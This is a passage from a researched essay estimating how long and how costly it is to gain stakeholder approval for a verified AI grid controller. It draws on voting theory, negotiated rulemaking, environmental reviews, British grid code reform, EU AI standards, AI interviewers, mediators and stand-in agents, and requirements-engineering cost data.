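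Real stakeholders read the same reports and talk to each other, so their decisions aren't independent and they tend to accept the same drafts. Drafters will also try to satisfy whoever rejected the first draft when they write the second. Both effects make unanimity easier than the table suggests, but stakeholders who hold out for a better deal make it harder.

The table also treats all overruled stakeholders alike. If one of the two who lose under the 18-vote rule represents people on home ventilators, the external cost could easily exceed the cost of a few months' delay. Buchanan and Tullock expected a group to use more inclusive rules for the decisions that could do the most harm. For a grid, a plain majority might approve routine updates, while changing the order in which districts lose power would need nearly everyone's approval. Suspending the controller should probably need only one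 vote, from the operator or the regulator, as long as the old controller is ready to take over.

*Negotiated rulemaking*, a procedure in American law, works much like this. A federal agency invites the people whom a planned regulation will affect to draft it together. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* (2006) explains that a committee normally has at most 25 members and must agree unanimously, unless it unanimously chooses another rule. Buchanan and Tullock likewise recommended choosing the voting rule unanimously, then using a rule that takes less time and effort for the decisions that follow.

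The committee's agreement doesn't bind the agency, which still has to publish the draft, take public comments and issue the final regulation. According to *In Memory of Phil Harter* (2023), Harter, the lawyer whose 1982 article shaped the procedure, wanted the agency's negotiator to explain what the agency would probably do if the talks failed. Disclosing this outcome, which bargaining theory calls the disagreement point, gives the other parties less room to exaggerate how well they would do without a deal. A regulator could do the same in negotiations over a grid controller at almost no cost.

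### Environmental reviews

A US federal agency must write an *environmental impact statement* before it approves a project likely to have significant environmental effects. The National Environmental Policy Act has required this since 1970, so there are decades of records showing how slow a careful public procedure can be.

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives the latest official figures, covering 1,903 statements. For statements finished in 2024, the median time from the notice that starts the process to the final statement was 2.2 years, down from 3.6 years in 2019. About 41 per cent of the 2024 statements took two years or less. Of all the statements since 2010, 118 took a year or less, and 15 took between 13 and 14 years. Very slow cases like these pull the average well above the median. In an earlier count of 1,161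 statements, which measured the time to the agency's signed decision, the Council on Environmental Quality (2018) found a median of 3.6 years and a mean of 4.5.

Consulting the public requires very little of this time. Under the rules that governed most of these reviews, people had at least 45 days to comment on a draft, which is about 6 per cent of 2.2 years. Early meetings to decide what to study add some more. The rest covers fieldwork, modelling, writing, coordination between agencies, and periods when nobody was working on the statement. The Council on Environmental Quality couldn't subtract those idle periods because agencies had not consistently recorded them.

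An agency must normally wait at least 30 days after the final statement before deciding, but the median gap was 2.8 months. For natural gas pipelines, an analysis in E&E News' *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint* found that the time between the finished review and the commission's approval was 178 days under President Biden and 102 days under President Trump, up to December 2025. Staff had completed their environmental documents before this period began, so the commission saved the time by deciding sooner.

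In 2023, Congress set a two-year deadline and page limits for impact statements. The deadline can't explain most of the improvement, since the median had already fallen to 2.5 years by 2021, and the Council considered it too early to judge the deadline's effect. The page limits have had a modest effect. Zapatka and Landau (2026) found in *NEPA by the Numbers* that the average statement on an energy project shrank from 317 pages to 269, but 35 per cent still exceeded 300, the maximum for even the most complex proposals. In January 2026 the Council formally repealed its government-wide regulations, which had been out of force since April 2025 (National Law Review, *CEQ Formally Repeals NEPA Regulations*, 2026). Agencies are now revising their own procedures, and most statements started under the revised procedures won't appear in the statistics for years.

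Shorter reviews may lead to more lawsuits and more losses in court. The R Street Institute (2021) reports that longer preparation correlates with court victories, and that agencies with short timelines, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely to be sued as other agencies. But the Forest Service also manages logging on land that many people care about, which could explain the higher rate regardless of how long its reviews took.

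A private deployment that builds nothing would rarely need an impact statement, but the review system's practice of sorting actions by risk would still be worth copying. Of roughly 32,000 energy-related reviews in the data that Zapatka and Landau analysed, 91 per cent were *categorical exclusions*, a short procedure that takes days or weeks and covers types of action that normally do little harm. Stakeholders could likewise agree in advance on the kinds of update to a controller that need no new vote.

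The other is *tiering*, in which an agency reviews a whole programme once and then writes a shorter review for each project. The median tiered impact statement took 593 days, compared with 1,087 for a standard one, a saving of 494 days per project. The programme-wide statement took 914 days, so the time saved on two projects more than makes up for it. This is only a rough guide, because the samples are small and overlap considerably, and agencies may tier their easier projects. It is still some of the better evidence that a first specification for electricity grids could make the second one quicker.

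### Rules that the affected parties negotiate

Negotiated rulemaking is closer than environmental review to what davidad had in mind, because the parties bargain over the text of a rule. Its supporters promised that it would prevent lawsuits and be faster than ordinary rulemaking, in which the agency drafts the rule itself and then invites comments.

Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, checked both promises against all 35 rules that US agencies had completed through negotiation by the end of 1996. The median time from the announcement of the talks to the final rule was 651 days, and the mean was 835 days, with a standard deviation of 577. Rules for drawbridges over the Chicago River took 179 days, while rules to protect farmworkers from pesticides took almost seven years. Agencies had also abandoned about one in five of the negotiations they announced.

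For his comparison, Coglianese used the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had negotiated more rules than any other agency. An earlier study by Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong had found that four of the EPA's negotiated rules took eleven months less, on average, than its substantial rules in general. Coglianese added the agency's other negotiated rules.

| EPA rules | Number | Mean days | Median days |
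|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial rules begun in the late 1980s | 150 | 1,108 | 872 |
| Negotiated, in the earlier study | 4 | 778 | 868 |
| Negotiated and completed by 1996 | 12 | 1,013 | 777 |
| The same, plus three unfinished rules | 15 | 1,129 | 1,104 |

The last row assumes that the agency finished the three remaining rules at the end of 1996, so it understates how long they took. Coglianese's own figures also omit the initial time spent deciding whether to negotiate and with whom, which seems to have taken about four months in the earlier study's cases. On this evidence, negotiation saves little or no time.

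Negotiating didn't add much time either, which matters more for an estimate of the overhead. The talks were often short. The EPA announced negotiations on cleaner petrol in February 1991, the parties had a deal by August, and the final rule appeared in February 1994. Bargaining took at most six or seven of the 36 months. For a rule on leaks from chemical equipment, the talks were over before Congress changed the underlying law in November 1990. The agency then made the deal part of a much larger rule, which it didn't publish until April 1994.

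But those short talks are demanding for participants. Schuck and Kochevar (2014), in *Reg Neg Redux*, cite a survey in which participants in negotiated rulemaking spent nearly twice as much, relative to their resources, as participants in ordinary rulemaking. A trade association can sustain this spending, but a residents' group may have to drop out. Siegler (1997), who represented the American Petroleum Institute in one of these negotiations, points out in *Regulatory Negotiations and Other Rulemaking Processes* that the organisations behind the negotiators also have to ratify their positions.

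### Whether taking part prevents lawsuits

Coglianese found that about 26 per cent of all the EPA's rules from 1987 to 1991 were challenged in court, as were 35 per cent of significant rules under two major laws. Six of the twelve negotiated rules were challenged. Government officials had often said that 80 per cent of the agency's rules ended up in court and that negotiation had cut this to 20 per cent, but Coglianese found no analysis behind the 80 per cent figure.

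The data don't show that negotiating makes lawsuits more likely. With only twelve negotiated rules, six or more would be challenged by chance about 21 per cent of the time even if they attracted lawsuits at the ordinary 35 per cent rate. If the rate had fallen to 20 per cent, that many challenges would happen only about 2 per cent of the time, so the promised benefit looks much less plausible than no effect.

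Harter replied in the same 1997 issue of the *Duke Law Journal* that these findings were "meaningless" and "fundamentally flawed". He argued that Coglianese had measured duration badly, ignored differences between lawsuits, and overlooked the better quality of negotiated rules. In *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, Coglianese (2001) answered that Harter had no credible evidence that negotiated rules were better.

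Schuck, who had proposed a form of negotiated rulemaking in 1979, and Kochevar defend it more carefully. They object that the comparison covers only one agency, and that the EPA may have negotiated its most contentious rules, which would have been slow and litigious anyway. This is a fair worry, but the choice of rules could also have made negotiation look better than it is, because agencies are legally supposed to choose rules on which a committee is reasonably likely to agree. Schuck and Kochevar think negotiation works best when the parties are easy to identify and likely to make concessions, and when the ordinary procedure has become very slow. For a grid controller, the companies involved are easy to identify, but the households are not.

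Individual cases are more informative than the totals about what participation can do. In 1991 the EPA proposed that a coal-fired power station near the Grand Canyon reduce its sulphur emissions to improve the view. The owners and environmental groups reached a deal after two months of intense negotiation. They had reportedly promised not to challenge a rule that followed the deal, and they kept that promise. But five irrigation districts that bought electricity from the station had not taken part in the negotiations, and they sued because they expected higher bills. The court upheld the rule a year and a half after the EPA issued it.

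Groups that take part in formal negotiations also sue, so including more groups would not be enough to prevent lawsuits. In at least four of the six challenges to formally negotiated rules, the challengers included groups that had been represented in the talks. One of them, an asbestos industry association, had signed the committee's statement. Often the dispute concerned something missed in the talks. The chemical industry had overlooked how the leak rule would treat compressors, and the Petroleum Institute objected when the EPA planned to publish data that refiners considered confidential.

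A private deployment could avoid some of this delay. Its stakeholders can sign a contract, which binds them in a way that a rulemaking committee's agreement does not, and name an arbitrator who must rule within weeks. The proof refers to the exact specification text they approve, so no agency rewrites it afterwards. But the contract binds only those who sign it, so others, such as an irrigation district downstream, can still sue.

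Most of the lawsuits were also fairly mild. The EPA settled several by amending a few provisions, and a legal challenge doesn't automatically suspend an American rule. For a team that fears litigation, the number of possible challengers therefore matters less than whether any of them could stop the controller while a court considers the case.

### Changing the rules of the British grid

Grid balancing was one of Dalrymple's examples, and in Britain industry codes set the rules for it. According to a UK government document on the codes, the Balancing and Settlement Code governs the mechanism through which the system operator buys and sells energy close to real time to keep supply and demand equal. The Connection and Use of System Code covers the terms on which companies connect to and pay for the transmission network. Under the system now being replaced, a company proposes a modification,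 a working group of industry experts develops it, a panel votes on a recommendation, and the energy regulator, Ofgem, decides on important changes.

A reform of transmission charges shows how long each stage of approval can take. National Grid formally proposed it in June 2012, after Ofgem had told it to. The industry's working group and panel spent about a year developing and arguing over the proposal. Ofgem then spent 13 months analysing and consulting before it approved a version in July 2014. Everyone spent another 21 months getting ready, and the new charges began in April 2016, 46 months after the proposal. RWE, a large generator, challenged the decision in court and lost in 2015, but this didn't delay the start. The change was unusually contentious because it moved money between generators in different parts of the country. Panels can approve minor changes without Ofgem, and these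 go through much faster.

The UK government and Ofgem have nevertheless decided that the industry should no longer run the process. Their joint response to a consultation (UK government and Ofgem, 2026) says that independent code managers, with stronger strategic direction, will deliver changes quickly and with greater confidence. The Balancing and Settlement Code is in the first phase of the reform, and Ofgem was still consulting on the detailed changes in April 2026 (*Energy code reform phase 1*, 2026). The UK government's *Energy code reform consultation impact assessment* warns that companies and code managers will need time to learn the new process, which may delay the benefits.

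The new voting rule falls far short of requiring unanimity. According to *Rewriting the rulebook*, a guide by the law firm HSF Kramer, a stakeholder forum with industry representatives and up to two consumer advocates must vote on each modification, but the vote is only advisory. The code manager must explain how it took the forum's views into account. Eligible parties can appeal against Ofgem's decisions to the Competition and Markets Authority, which may overturn them or send them back. The UK government notes that this appeal allows broader grounds than an ordinary court review.

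In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, Britain is cutting the decision cost by removing everyone's power to block, and limiting the external cost with a duty to give reasons and a right of appeal. This could work well for verified AI, but it gives up davidad's idea that the stakeholders themselves decide, and it relies on a regulator they all accept.

If a grid controller only helps the operator choose among actions that the codes already permit, the operator can adopt it under its existing licence. If it changes who gets paid for balancing, or who has to respond to an instruction, the project must first get a code modified and wait in the queue for modifications. An engineering team can save a year or more by finding out early which kind of controller it is building.

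### European standards for high-risk AI

A grid controller in the European Union would face another procedure. The EU's AI Act classifies AI safety components in the electricity supply as high-risk and sets general duties for them, such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight. Technical standards are supposed to turn these duties into requirements an engineer can check. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to have met the corresponding duty.

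In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by the end of April 2025. They missed that deadline, and in late 2025 they were aiming for the end of 2026, months after the main high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties. The amendment came into force in July 2026 and moved their start date to December 2027 for most uses, including electricity supply, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery.

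The late standards were one reason for the postponement, as the Commission said. Many member states had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the duties, and companies had lobbied hard for a lighter and later law.

Most of the delay came during drafting, and it is difficult to divide between negotiation and analysis because the committee was doing both at once. No established method existed for much of what the Commission had asked for, such as testing an AI system for risks to fundamental rights, so the experts had to invent the content while they sought consensus on it. The usual procedure then adds a public enquiry and a final vote weighted by country. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that the most delayed drafts could skip the final vote if they did well enough in the enquiry, which saves some months.

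The stakeholders of a single deployment have an easier job, since they can settle on one threshold for one grid and don't need wording that suits every high-risk system in 27 countries. But if nobody yet knows how to measure what a stakeholder wants to limit, they too would have to wait for the research before voting on the limit.

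## Using AI to interview, mediate and stand in for stakeholders

Before stakeholders can vote on a policy, they have to answer questions, discuss drafts and read what others have written. AI can now do part of this work. An AI interviewer can question many people at once, an AI mediator can draft statements that a group might accept, and an AI stand-in can predict a person's answers or argue on their behalf. Interviewers and mediators reduce the organizer's costs by replacing staff, but only stand-ins save stakeholders much time.

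### Interviews without an interviewer

In an AI interview, the team writes the main questions, and a language model reads each answer and either asks a follow-up or moves on. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) points out that nobody has to schedule anything, because participants open a link whenever it suits them. For their study of losers' consent, Fulay and colleagues completed more than 90 spoken AI interviews of 45 minutes each in two days. One human interviewer would have needed about two weeks.

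An AI interviewer's speed is useful only if the answers are good. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 students to be interviewed by text chat, by either a human or an AI, about times they had needed help with their studies. The median interview lasted 28 or 29 minutes in both groups. But the AI took 3 seconds to write a follow-up and the humans took 39, so the AI asked 31 questions on average and the humans 14. The AI's interviews also produced 65 per cent more text.

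Two coders rated the answers from 1 to 5. Relevance averaged 4.9 in both groups, and detail averaged 3.6 with the AI and 3.8 with the humans. With so few participants, the humans' true advantage in detail could be as large as 0.7 points. Five of the 20 people who talked to the AI skipped a total of 22 questions, while nobody skipped a question from a human. Skipping is a drawback for elicitation because the questions people would rather avoid may be the ones that reveal what they would refuse to accept.

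The human interviewers had some training but were not experts, and they had to type. An expert who visits a household in person would probably learn more. But the AI was a small model that the researchers ran themselves, far weaker than today's best models. On the first day it repeated questions and once wrote long off-topic passages, so a team should test its AI interviewer before inviting real stakeholders.

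AI can also help analyse stakeholders' answers. The UK's Independent Water Commission received more than 50,000 responses to its review. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, a tool called Consult sorted them into themes in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. If the checking is priced at £50 an hour, the analysis cost about £1,340 in total. Analysing a consultation by hand costs up to £100,000 and takes months, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

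The government reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 per cent of the time. This comparison favours Consult, which had two chances to match. The F1 score, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, is fairer. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other, so Consult still did at least as well as a person. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* also found the department's own tool accurate, with people reviewing and amending its output.

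An AI tool can sort comments into themes more easily than it can spot the one comment that should change the specification. If a single respondent mentions a ventilator with a four-hour battery, the tool may correctly file it under "reliability" with thousands of other comments. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, note that AI summaries often underrepresent minority views. The water commission's team still reviewed stakeholders' responses in detail by hand.

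### Drafting statements a group can accept

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. It handles a question in about 15 minutes:

1. About five people each write a short private opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
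2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. Another model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on the opinion they wrote.
4. A ranked-choice voting method combines the predicted rankings and selects the best drafts.
5. The participants rank these drafts themselves and criticise the winner. The machine then revises it, and they rank the new versions.

In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and received some training, plus a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Participants chose the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The machine wrote its statements in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. The machine's margin was modest, and professional mediators might have done better than these amateurs.

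The discussions also brought people's views closer together. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Groups that only read one another's opinions did not converge. But when a human mediator's statement won, the group converged about as much as with the machine, so the benefit may come from having a mediator, whether human or machine.

The machine's first statements gave minority opinions about 29 per cent of the weight, which matched their share of the groups. After the round of criticism, their weight rose to 36 per cent. But participants' own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

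The test closest to a real consultation was an online assembly of 200 people, selected to resemble the UK population, who discussed nine questions in three one-hour sessions. The participants spent 600 hours in total. A human mediator for every group of five would have added 120 hours, so using an AI mediator instead would save at most a sixth of the combined time.

An average citizens' assembly takes almost 12,000 participant-hours. The online assembly took less mostly because its members heard no experts and had no fact-finding phase. The machine doesn't check facts either, so if a group misunderstands how a grid works, its statement may be well written but repeat the mistake. Some people may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) warns that certain groups can be much less willing to accept AI mediation.

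Other critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with what Habermas meant by deliberation, which he did not think should aim at consensus. Specifications also pose a practical problem, because people can agree on words without agreeing on numbers.

An experiment with simulated people shows how easily this happens. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), AI agents represented these people in 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest permitted round because the agents already agreed. To get real disagreement, the researchers switched to dividing a fixed budget among four priorities. A grid specification is more like the budget task, since a lower limit on blackouts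 raises somebody's bill.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of turning opinions into a group statement, and had two AI judges rate how ready each statement was to put into practice. A statement that scores 4 on their scale names who must act and gives the binding figures, as a specification must. Statements from the most representative method scored only 2.2 from one judge and 1.5 from the other. Telling a language model to be specific raised the scores to 3.9 and 2.9. The paper concludes that specific statements are less representative, but only one of the judges found a large loss of representativeness.

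### Public input at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic is one of two AI companies that have used public input to write rules for their chatbots. It trains its models with a "constitution", a list of principles in plain language. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, it asked 1,002 American adults to help write an alternative constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them, or about 38 votes each. If each vote took ten seconds, the average participant spent a little over six minutes voting.

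The staff's work was harder to automate. Moderators rewrote unclear statements and removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, which left 275 statements. Software divided the participants into two groups with similar opinions, then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A statement would score 0.59 if 99 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other agreed with it, and 0.74 if 86 per cent of both did. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would enter the constitution.

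Like Nash's bargaining rule, this penalises an option that leaves one side out. But it protects a minority only if the software identifies that minority as a group. The software would put people on home ventilators in whichever group shared their other opinions.

Two people then split the statements into separate ideas by hand, and the team kept the top 95 to match the number in Anthropic's constitution. A model trained on these 95 showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's constitution and did equally well at language and mathematics.

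For *Collective alignment* (August 2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explain their choices. At five minutes per prompt, this would take each person 25 to 100 minutes. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of an AI model that applied the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time.

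Where they disagreed, OpenAI tried two ways of proposing changes to the Model Spec. In one, a reasoning model did all the work, and in the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The automated method could handle responses from far more people, but only the researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which changes to adopt, postpone or reject. The company did not ask the participants whether the proposed rules matched what they meant, and it acknowledges that a process with many automated parts may not be legitimate enough. Participation was short in both companies' exercises because participants reacted to single items and staff assembled the rules. Stakeholders in davidad's architecture would also have to understand the complete specification and decide whether to approve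 it.

### Stand-ins that predict or argue

A *digital twin* is an AI model that answers new questions as a particular person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a study that built twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour AI interviews. Because people change their answers, the researchers divided each twin's accuracy by how consistently the person answered the same questions two weeks later. The twins scored 0.83 on a general opinion survey, compared with 0.74 for twins built only from demographic details. The two hours of interviewing therefore added fairly little.

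If somebody repeats 80 per cent of their answers, a score of 0.83 means that the twin gets about 66 per cent right. In economic games, which are closer to bargaining, the interview-based twins scored only 0.66. Responses to prices are also difficult to predict. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) used 500 answers per person to predict responses to pricing questions. A small language model was right 56 to 57 per cent of the time with the full answers, and about 62 per cent with a better summary of them. A team should therefore probably ask households directly what they would pay to avoid a blackout, rather than rely on twins.

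Twins are better at predicting averages than at reproducing the range of opinion. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), their judgements of fairness were close to those of real people on average, but varied less. They also exaggerated how closely people's policy views follow their ideology. A team that relied on twins could predict the typical household's needs correctly but overlook the people for whom a power cut is dangerous.

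A stand-in can also take part in a discussion. On Habermolt, a platform Low and colleagues built, an agent interviews its user, remembers what it learns, and joins debates while the user is away. At the time of the paper, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 debates. Users can inspect and correct everything their agent writes.

In practice, only 8 of the 91 users whose platform-run agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one. The agents also sounded alike. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written without the user began with the same phrase. Opinions were more varied when agents had just interviewed their user on the topic, although there were only 33 such opinions. Longer profiles did not make opinions more distinctive, so a team can't fix the similarity just by collecting more background information.

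Anthis and colleagues tested whether people like being represented this way. They asked 746 Americans to try three ways of dividing a budget for AI safety, each on a randomly chosen topic:

- They discussed it themselves with four AI agents playing other people.
- An agent interviewed them and then argued for them in the discussion.
- A single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone.

Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part, 6.9 for being represented, and 6.1 for the single AI. Anthis and colleagues calculate from a separate questionnaire that representation closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and taking part. On the ratings out of 10, it closed only about half. Taking part and being represented did not differ significantly on fairness. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, although one felt that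 the agent had been "steamrolled".

No participant debated with another human. When the researchers asked people to compare using an agent with direct discussion among humans, opinion split evenly. This is encouraging for the use of AI stand-ins, but nobody in the study was affected by the budget they helped to set.

### Whether elicitation will become nearly free

Suppose 200 householders help to write a grid specification. Each gives a 45-minute interview, attends three one-hour sessions in a group of five, and spends an hour reading the draft and deciding whether to approve it. Assume that a human analyst takes an hour to summarise an interview, and that staff take six minutes to check a summary written by AI.

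| Task | Stakeholders' hours | Staff hours without AI | Staff hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Summarising the interviews | 0 | 200 | 20 |
| Group sessions | 600 | 120 | 0 |
| Reading and approving the draft | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 950 | 470 | 20 |

AI cuts staff hours by 96 per cent, not counting the work of setting up the software. At £50 an hour, the organiser's bill for these tasks falls from £23,500 to £1,000, which is very little compared with the value of a grid controller. But total hours, including the stakeholders' own, fall by only about a third. If AI stand-ins attend the group sessions in place of stakeholders, the total falls by about three quarters, and most of the remaining time goes on interviews and reading.

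An hour for reading may be too little, since people often misjudged even the short formal specifications for a simple game. AI summaries and test cases can speed up the reading, but the low revision rate on Habermolt suggests that most people won't check these aids against the text unless the process requires it.

Persuading stakeholders to accept a decision they opposed also takes up their time. Fulay and colleagues showed 181 online workers decisions that went against their stated preferences, on topics such as the minimum wage. Those who could explore an interactive map of other participants, with recordings of their experiences, rated the decisions as more legitimate and reported more trust and understanding than people who didn't see the map. The map did not consistently make them more curious about others or more willing to engage with them. AI made the map practical to build by running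 the interviews and selecting the excerpts, but participants still had to spend time listening.

Strategic behaviour may get worse as discussion gets cheaper. In 5,947 simulated budget debates, Anthis and colleagues varied the instructions people gave their agents. Agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Speaking later also increased an agent's influence, as did running on Claude Opus 5 rather than any of the four other models in the main experiment. In the study with real people, participants with less cooperative agents rated being represented more favourably relative to taking part themselves.

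Each stakeholder has a reason to send a stubborn agent, and a network operator can afford a better agent than a residents' association can. The organisers could give every stakeholder the same model and limit the number of turns each has to speak. Anthis and colleagues suggest such speaking budgets but have not tested them. About 80 per cent of their participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

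The aggregation rule can also help limit exaggeration. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that a mediator that adds up strengths of preference may reward people who dramatically overstate their feelings. The Habermas Machine combines rankings instead. A grid negotiation that uses the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky rule needs more than rankings, and an agent can misstate its owner's gains and disagreement value as easily as the owner can.

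### Whether a stand-in can agree on someone's behalf

Supporters of stand-ins can point out that most people already have no direct say in most decisions. MPs, trade unions and consumer charities speak for them, often without asking their views on the issue. An agent that has interviewed its user for an hour may know more about their views on power cuts than their MP does, and it is accountable only to that user. Low and colleagues argue that delegation could give people a say in decisions they would otherwise have no part in. Anthis and colleagues say that agents could discuss technical or confidential material that organisations can't share with the public, though they want agents to amplify human input rather than replace it.

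Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, reject the use of such systems for binding decisions. They argue that a group has no single will for an algorithm to find, and that different procedures produce different, equally reasonable pictures of what people want. In their view, the output should therefore guide a group's decision without prescribing it. This is a serious objection to a bargaining solver fed by digital twins, because the proof would bind the controller to a specification that no stakeholder had chosen.

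Enríquez and colleagues object that people change their minds when they have to understand others and justify themselves, and that nobody can speed this up without losing some of the benefit. Anthis and colleagues' data support this only weakly. People changed their own budgets by 15.4 percentage points on average when they took part and by 13.9 when an agent took part for them, so most of the change happened without the discussion. But these were brief exercises, and some of the change may just be people answering inconsistently when asked the same question twice.

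Revel and Pénigaud's argument is strongest against stand-ins that nobody authorised. Election results also depend on the procedure, yet they still bind people, partly because voters know the rules and can vote again. A householder could knowingly give an agent similar authority. But a right to correct the agent afterwards is a weak safeguard if fewer than one user in ten uses it, and it comes too late for someone who has already lost power.

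A narrower mandate would work better. Human negotiators can often settle within certain limits but must consult their members about anything else. A householder could similarly let an agent accept any policy that causes at most two hours of blackouts a year and raises their bill by at most £30, and require it to ask about any other policy. The agent could attend all the meetings, and the householder would still decide on the policies most likely to hurt them. For someone on a ventilator, the team should ask a person to confirm even the limits, since an error in the agent's memory could be fatal.

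## Estimating the effort for a first deployment and for later ones

A team usually needs a budget for the whole specification phase before it has interviewed anyone. Pricing every interview, meeting and vote separately tends to miss the work between them, such as rewriting drafts, chasing replies and explaining one group's wishes to another. Engineering firms have recorded the cost of specification work as a whole for decades. A team can use their records to estimate the phase as a typical share of the project's total effort, or it can count its requirements and apply a formula fitted to past projects.

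### What projects spend on requirements

Hofmann and Lehner (2001), in *Requirements engineering as a success factor in software projects*, studied 15 teams in telecommunications and banking. Their average project took 16.5 months and about 120 person-months of work. Requirements engineering took 15.7 per cent of the effort (roughly 19 person-months) but 38.6 per cent of the duration (more than six months). About three people at a time therefore worked on requirements, compared with an average of seven on the project as a whole. Requirements work takes a long time for the labour it uses, probably because much of that time is spent waiting for other people.

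The most successful teams spent more, about 28 per cent of their total effort. They spent 11 per cent on elicitation, 10 per cent on modelling and 7 per cent on checking the results. The study covered only 15 teams, so the most successful group included only a handful of projects.

Money alone doesn't produce good requirements. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) surveyed practitioners at 228 companies in 10 countries, who chose their five most critical problems from a list of 21. Nearly half chose incomplete or hidden requirements, about two fifths poor communication between the team and the customer, and a third requirements that kept changing. In an earlier analysis of the Austrian and Brazilian answers, practitioners mostly blamed incomplete requirements on a lack of training, experience or knowledge of the customer's field, and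 on customers who were unclear about what they needed.

These opinions about causes are plausible for a grid. A facilitator who has worked in a control room may find more hidden requirements than holding several extra workshops would reveal.

### Whether early spending pays for itself

Many engineers believe that early work saves more than it costs. Much of their evidence is about *systems engineering*, which covers requirements, overall design, integration and testing, and so is broader than elicitation.

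The best-known data come from Werner Gruhl of NASA, who compared 32 major programmes from the 1970s and 1980s. *Value of Systems Engineering* (Honour, 2004) reproduces his graph of each programme's cost overrun against the share of its planned budget spent on "definition", NASA's first two project phases. Most programmes spent less than 10 per cent on definition and overran by well over 40 per cent. Those that spent more overran less, up to a share of about 15 per cent, and the trend line accounts for 52 per cent of the variation.

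A small part of this pattern is arithmetic. Gruhl counted definition spending in both the planned and the actual cost, so a larger definition share lowers the percentage overrun. If everything after definition costs 60 per cent more than planned, the overall overrun is 57 per cent when definition takes 5 per cent of the plan, and 51 per cent when it takes 15. The differences between the programmes were much larger than these six percentage points.

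Later NASA data are a more serious problem for the argument. The National Research Council's *Controlling Cost Growth of NASA Earth and Space Science Missions* (2010) reviews two studies that found no correlation between cost growth and the share of funds spent in the second phase, Phase B. The review suggests that this is because both studies measured growth from an estimate made at the start of Phase B. If Phase B work revealed that an instrument would cost twice as much as expected, they counted the extra cost as growth. A baseline set after Phase B would have included that cost. One of the two studies still recommended more time and money for the early phases.

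Stakeholder work could be blamed unfairly in the same way. If a developer sets the budget first and then learns from households that the controller must protect people on home ventilators, elicitation will seem to have caused an overrun. But the developer would have had to meet that need anyway, or face the consequences of ignoring it.

Honour also surveyed 43 projects. His later doctoral thesis, *Systems engineering return on investment*, puts the best level of systems engineering for a typical programme at 14.4 per cent of total cost. *Why Systems Don't Measure Up*, a presentation from his company, Honourcode, shows how the estimated return falls as effort rises. Programmes that did very little systems engineering overran by 53 per cent, and another dollar spent on it would have saved $7. The median programme overran by 15 per cent and would have saved $3.50. At the optimum, the overrun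 was 3 per cent and the extra dollar would have saved nothing.

These figures probably overstate the benefit. Honour's 2004 definition of effort multiplies systems engineering's share of programme cost by the quality of the work, as rated by the project's own staff. People who have just finished a successful project are likely to rate its engineering highly, which creates a correlation between effort and success even if the engineering made no difference. The share can also create a false correlation if "programme cost" means the final cost. If a project budgets $1 million of $10 million for systems engineering, the share is 10 per cent. If problems elsewhere raise the total to $15.3 million, the share falls to 6.5 per cent, and too little systems engineering appears to have caused the overrun.

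Careful early work and finishing on budget may also have a common cause, since a well-run organisation with a patient customer is more likely to do both. Comparing projects within one organisation partly controls for this. Honour describes an IBM software division that tracked three projects using its old methods and five using new systems engineering practices. The cost per unit of work fell from $1,350 to $944, or 30 per cent. But one unusually cheap project accounts for 40 per cent of the work in the second group. Without it, the average is about $1,110 and the fall is 18 per cent.

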